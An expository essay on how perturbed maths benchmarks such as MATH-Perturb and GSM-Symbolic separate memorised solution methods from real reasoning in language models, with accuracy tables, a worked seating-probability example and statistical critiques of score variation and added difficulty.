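A model that has memorised a method can still solve a problem with new numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore also changed problems so that the original method no longer works. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set based on American high-school competitions, and wrote two new versions of each. The original method solves only one of them. Both versions have new answers and stay as close to the original wording as possible.

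In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver has to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in ten of them the three sit in consecutive seats, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but now with the second presenter in the middle. Only two of the six possible seating orders satisfy this, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. In the published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

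The table compares this change with two simpler ones, added here for illustration.

| Change to the problem | Correct answer | Would reciting "1/12" work? | Would the old method work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three people sing instead of presenting | 1/12 | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve people sit at the table | 3/55 | No | Yes |
| The order of the presenters matters | 1/36 | No | No |

Changing a problem in ways that preserve its answer can show that a model is sensitive to irrelevant details, but a model that recites a memorised answer will pass. Changing the numbers so that the answer also changes can reveal this memorisation, but only a change to the problem's structure can reveal that a model applies a method where it doesn't fit.

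Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without calculators or other tools. The table gives the percent accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Original problems | New version, same method | New version, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
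| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows the clearest signs of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After small changes to the problems that left the solution method intact, it solved 7 to 8% from each set. The strongest models did almost as well after such changes, but every model did much worse when the changes made the original method fail.

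### Faulty problems and ordinary variation

An altered problem can have a wrong answer key or more than one reasonable reading. To catch these flaws, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. Huang and colleagues had a second person check each answer, then reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

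These checks find wrong answers more easily than ambiguous wording. In school problems, every number usually matters, so a solver might take the remark about small kiwis as a clumsy instruction to leave them out. To test whether models had only misunderstood the convention, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight other solved problems with irrelevant extra clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This weakens the objection for those two models, but giving the same problems to people would test it more directly.

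Chance variation can also look like fragility. Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that scores differed widely between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but chance alone could produce spreads this large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18.

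When Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened problems by adding clauses that required more work, accuracy fell and its spread grew. They took the wider spread as a sign that models were matching patterns. But by the same calculation, lower accuracy alone would widen the spread. On 100 problems, the standard deviation is about two percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy and nearly five for one with 70%.

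The shift in average accuracy is better evidence, because each average covers 5,000 problems. But it is still measured against a single set of 100 original problems, which might have slightly easier numbers than the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose similar ranges of numbers to prevent this, and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic.

Small samples cause similar problems in image tests. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that two models had both handled correctly, and each model then got three wrong. With three errors in 100, a model's true failure rate could be between less than 1% and about 8%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points between the models. The published *VLM-RobustBench* scores on MMMU-Pro also seem to come from fewer questions than the stated 532. For example,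 no whole number of right answers out of 532 gives the reported score of 31.5%, whereas all the clean scores fit a sample of 324. With 324 questions, each one would be worth about 0.3 percentage points.

### Added difficulty

Harder problems lower a model's scores even if it extrapolates well. This is the most serious objection to MATH-Perturb, because Huang and colleagues deliberately wrote versions that require harder skills, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these changes make the problems somewhat more complex. So failed extrapolation can't explain all of the 16-point gap between o1-mini's scores on the two new versions.

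In reply, Huang and colleagues read 20 mistakes by o1-mini and 20 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. In one case, the altered problem asked for the smallest whole number that solves an equation. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both, as the original problem had required. Such mistakes are hard to explain by the problem's difficulty. But with only 20 mistakes sampled per model, the true share for o1-mini could easily be 20% or 60%, and deciding why a model made a mistake involves some judgement.

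The results by source don't show whether memorised methods were the main cause. If they were, one might expect models to do worse on altered problems whose originals came from MATH's training set than on those from its test set. o1-mini scored 79.3% on the first group and 77.4% on the second, while GPT-4o scored 37.8% and 41.7%. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, but the test set is also public, so the models may have trained on both.

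Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution before testing them on the altered one. The large models then solved many altered problems they had previously got wrong, but failed on many they had solved before. The net gain was under five points for most models. The altered problem was equally hard in both conditions, so the new failures suggest that the original solution misled the models.

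Some answers would have changed anyway. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the altered seating problem 20 times, it was right half the time. A fairer comparison would also show the model an unrelated solved problem and count how many answers change. To distinguish more directly between errors caused by difficulty and errors caused by misapplied methods, a tester could have people solve both the altered problems and unfamiliar ones, then compare models on problems that people find equally hard.

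### Results on 2026 models

Molmo2, which its developers described in January 2026, is the newest model in these image tests. It had the largest single loss of any family on MMBench, 33.9 points under strong upsampling, but was more robust to noise than InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. BENCH-C also tested two commercial models, ChatGPT-4 Omni and Qwen3-VL-Plus, on only 100 questions, and each lost about eight points. The MATH-Perturb results date from February 2025, and the GSM-Symbolic results cover models from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so we can't tell from them whether those models still make the same mistakes.

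The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so a tester can run them on a current model with fresh numbers, which prevents the model from reciting published answers. But a developer may have trained the model on other versions of the same templates, and a high score would then show that it can repeat a familiar method with new numbers. To test whether the model recognises when the method no longer applies, the tester would have to change problems in new ways, as was done with the seating problem.
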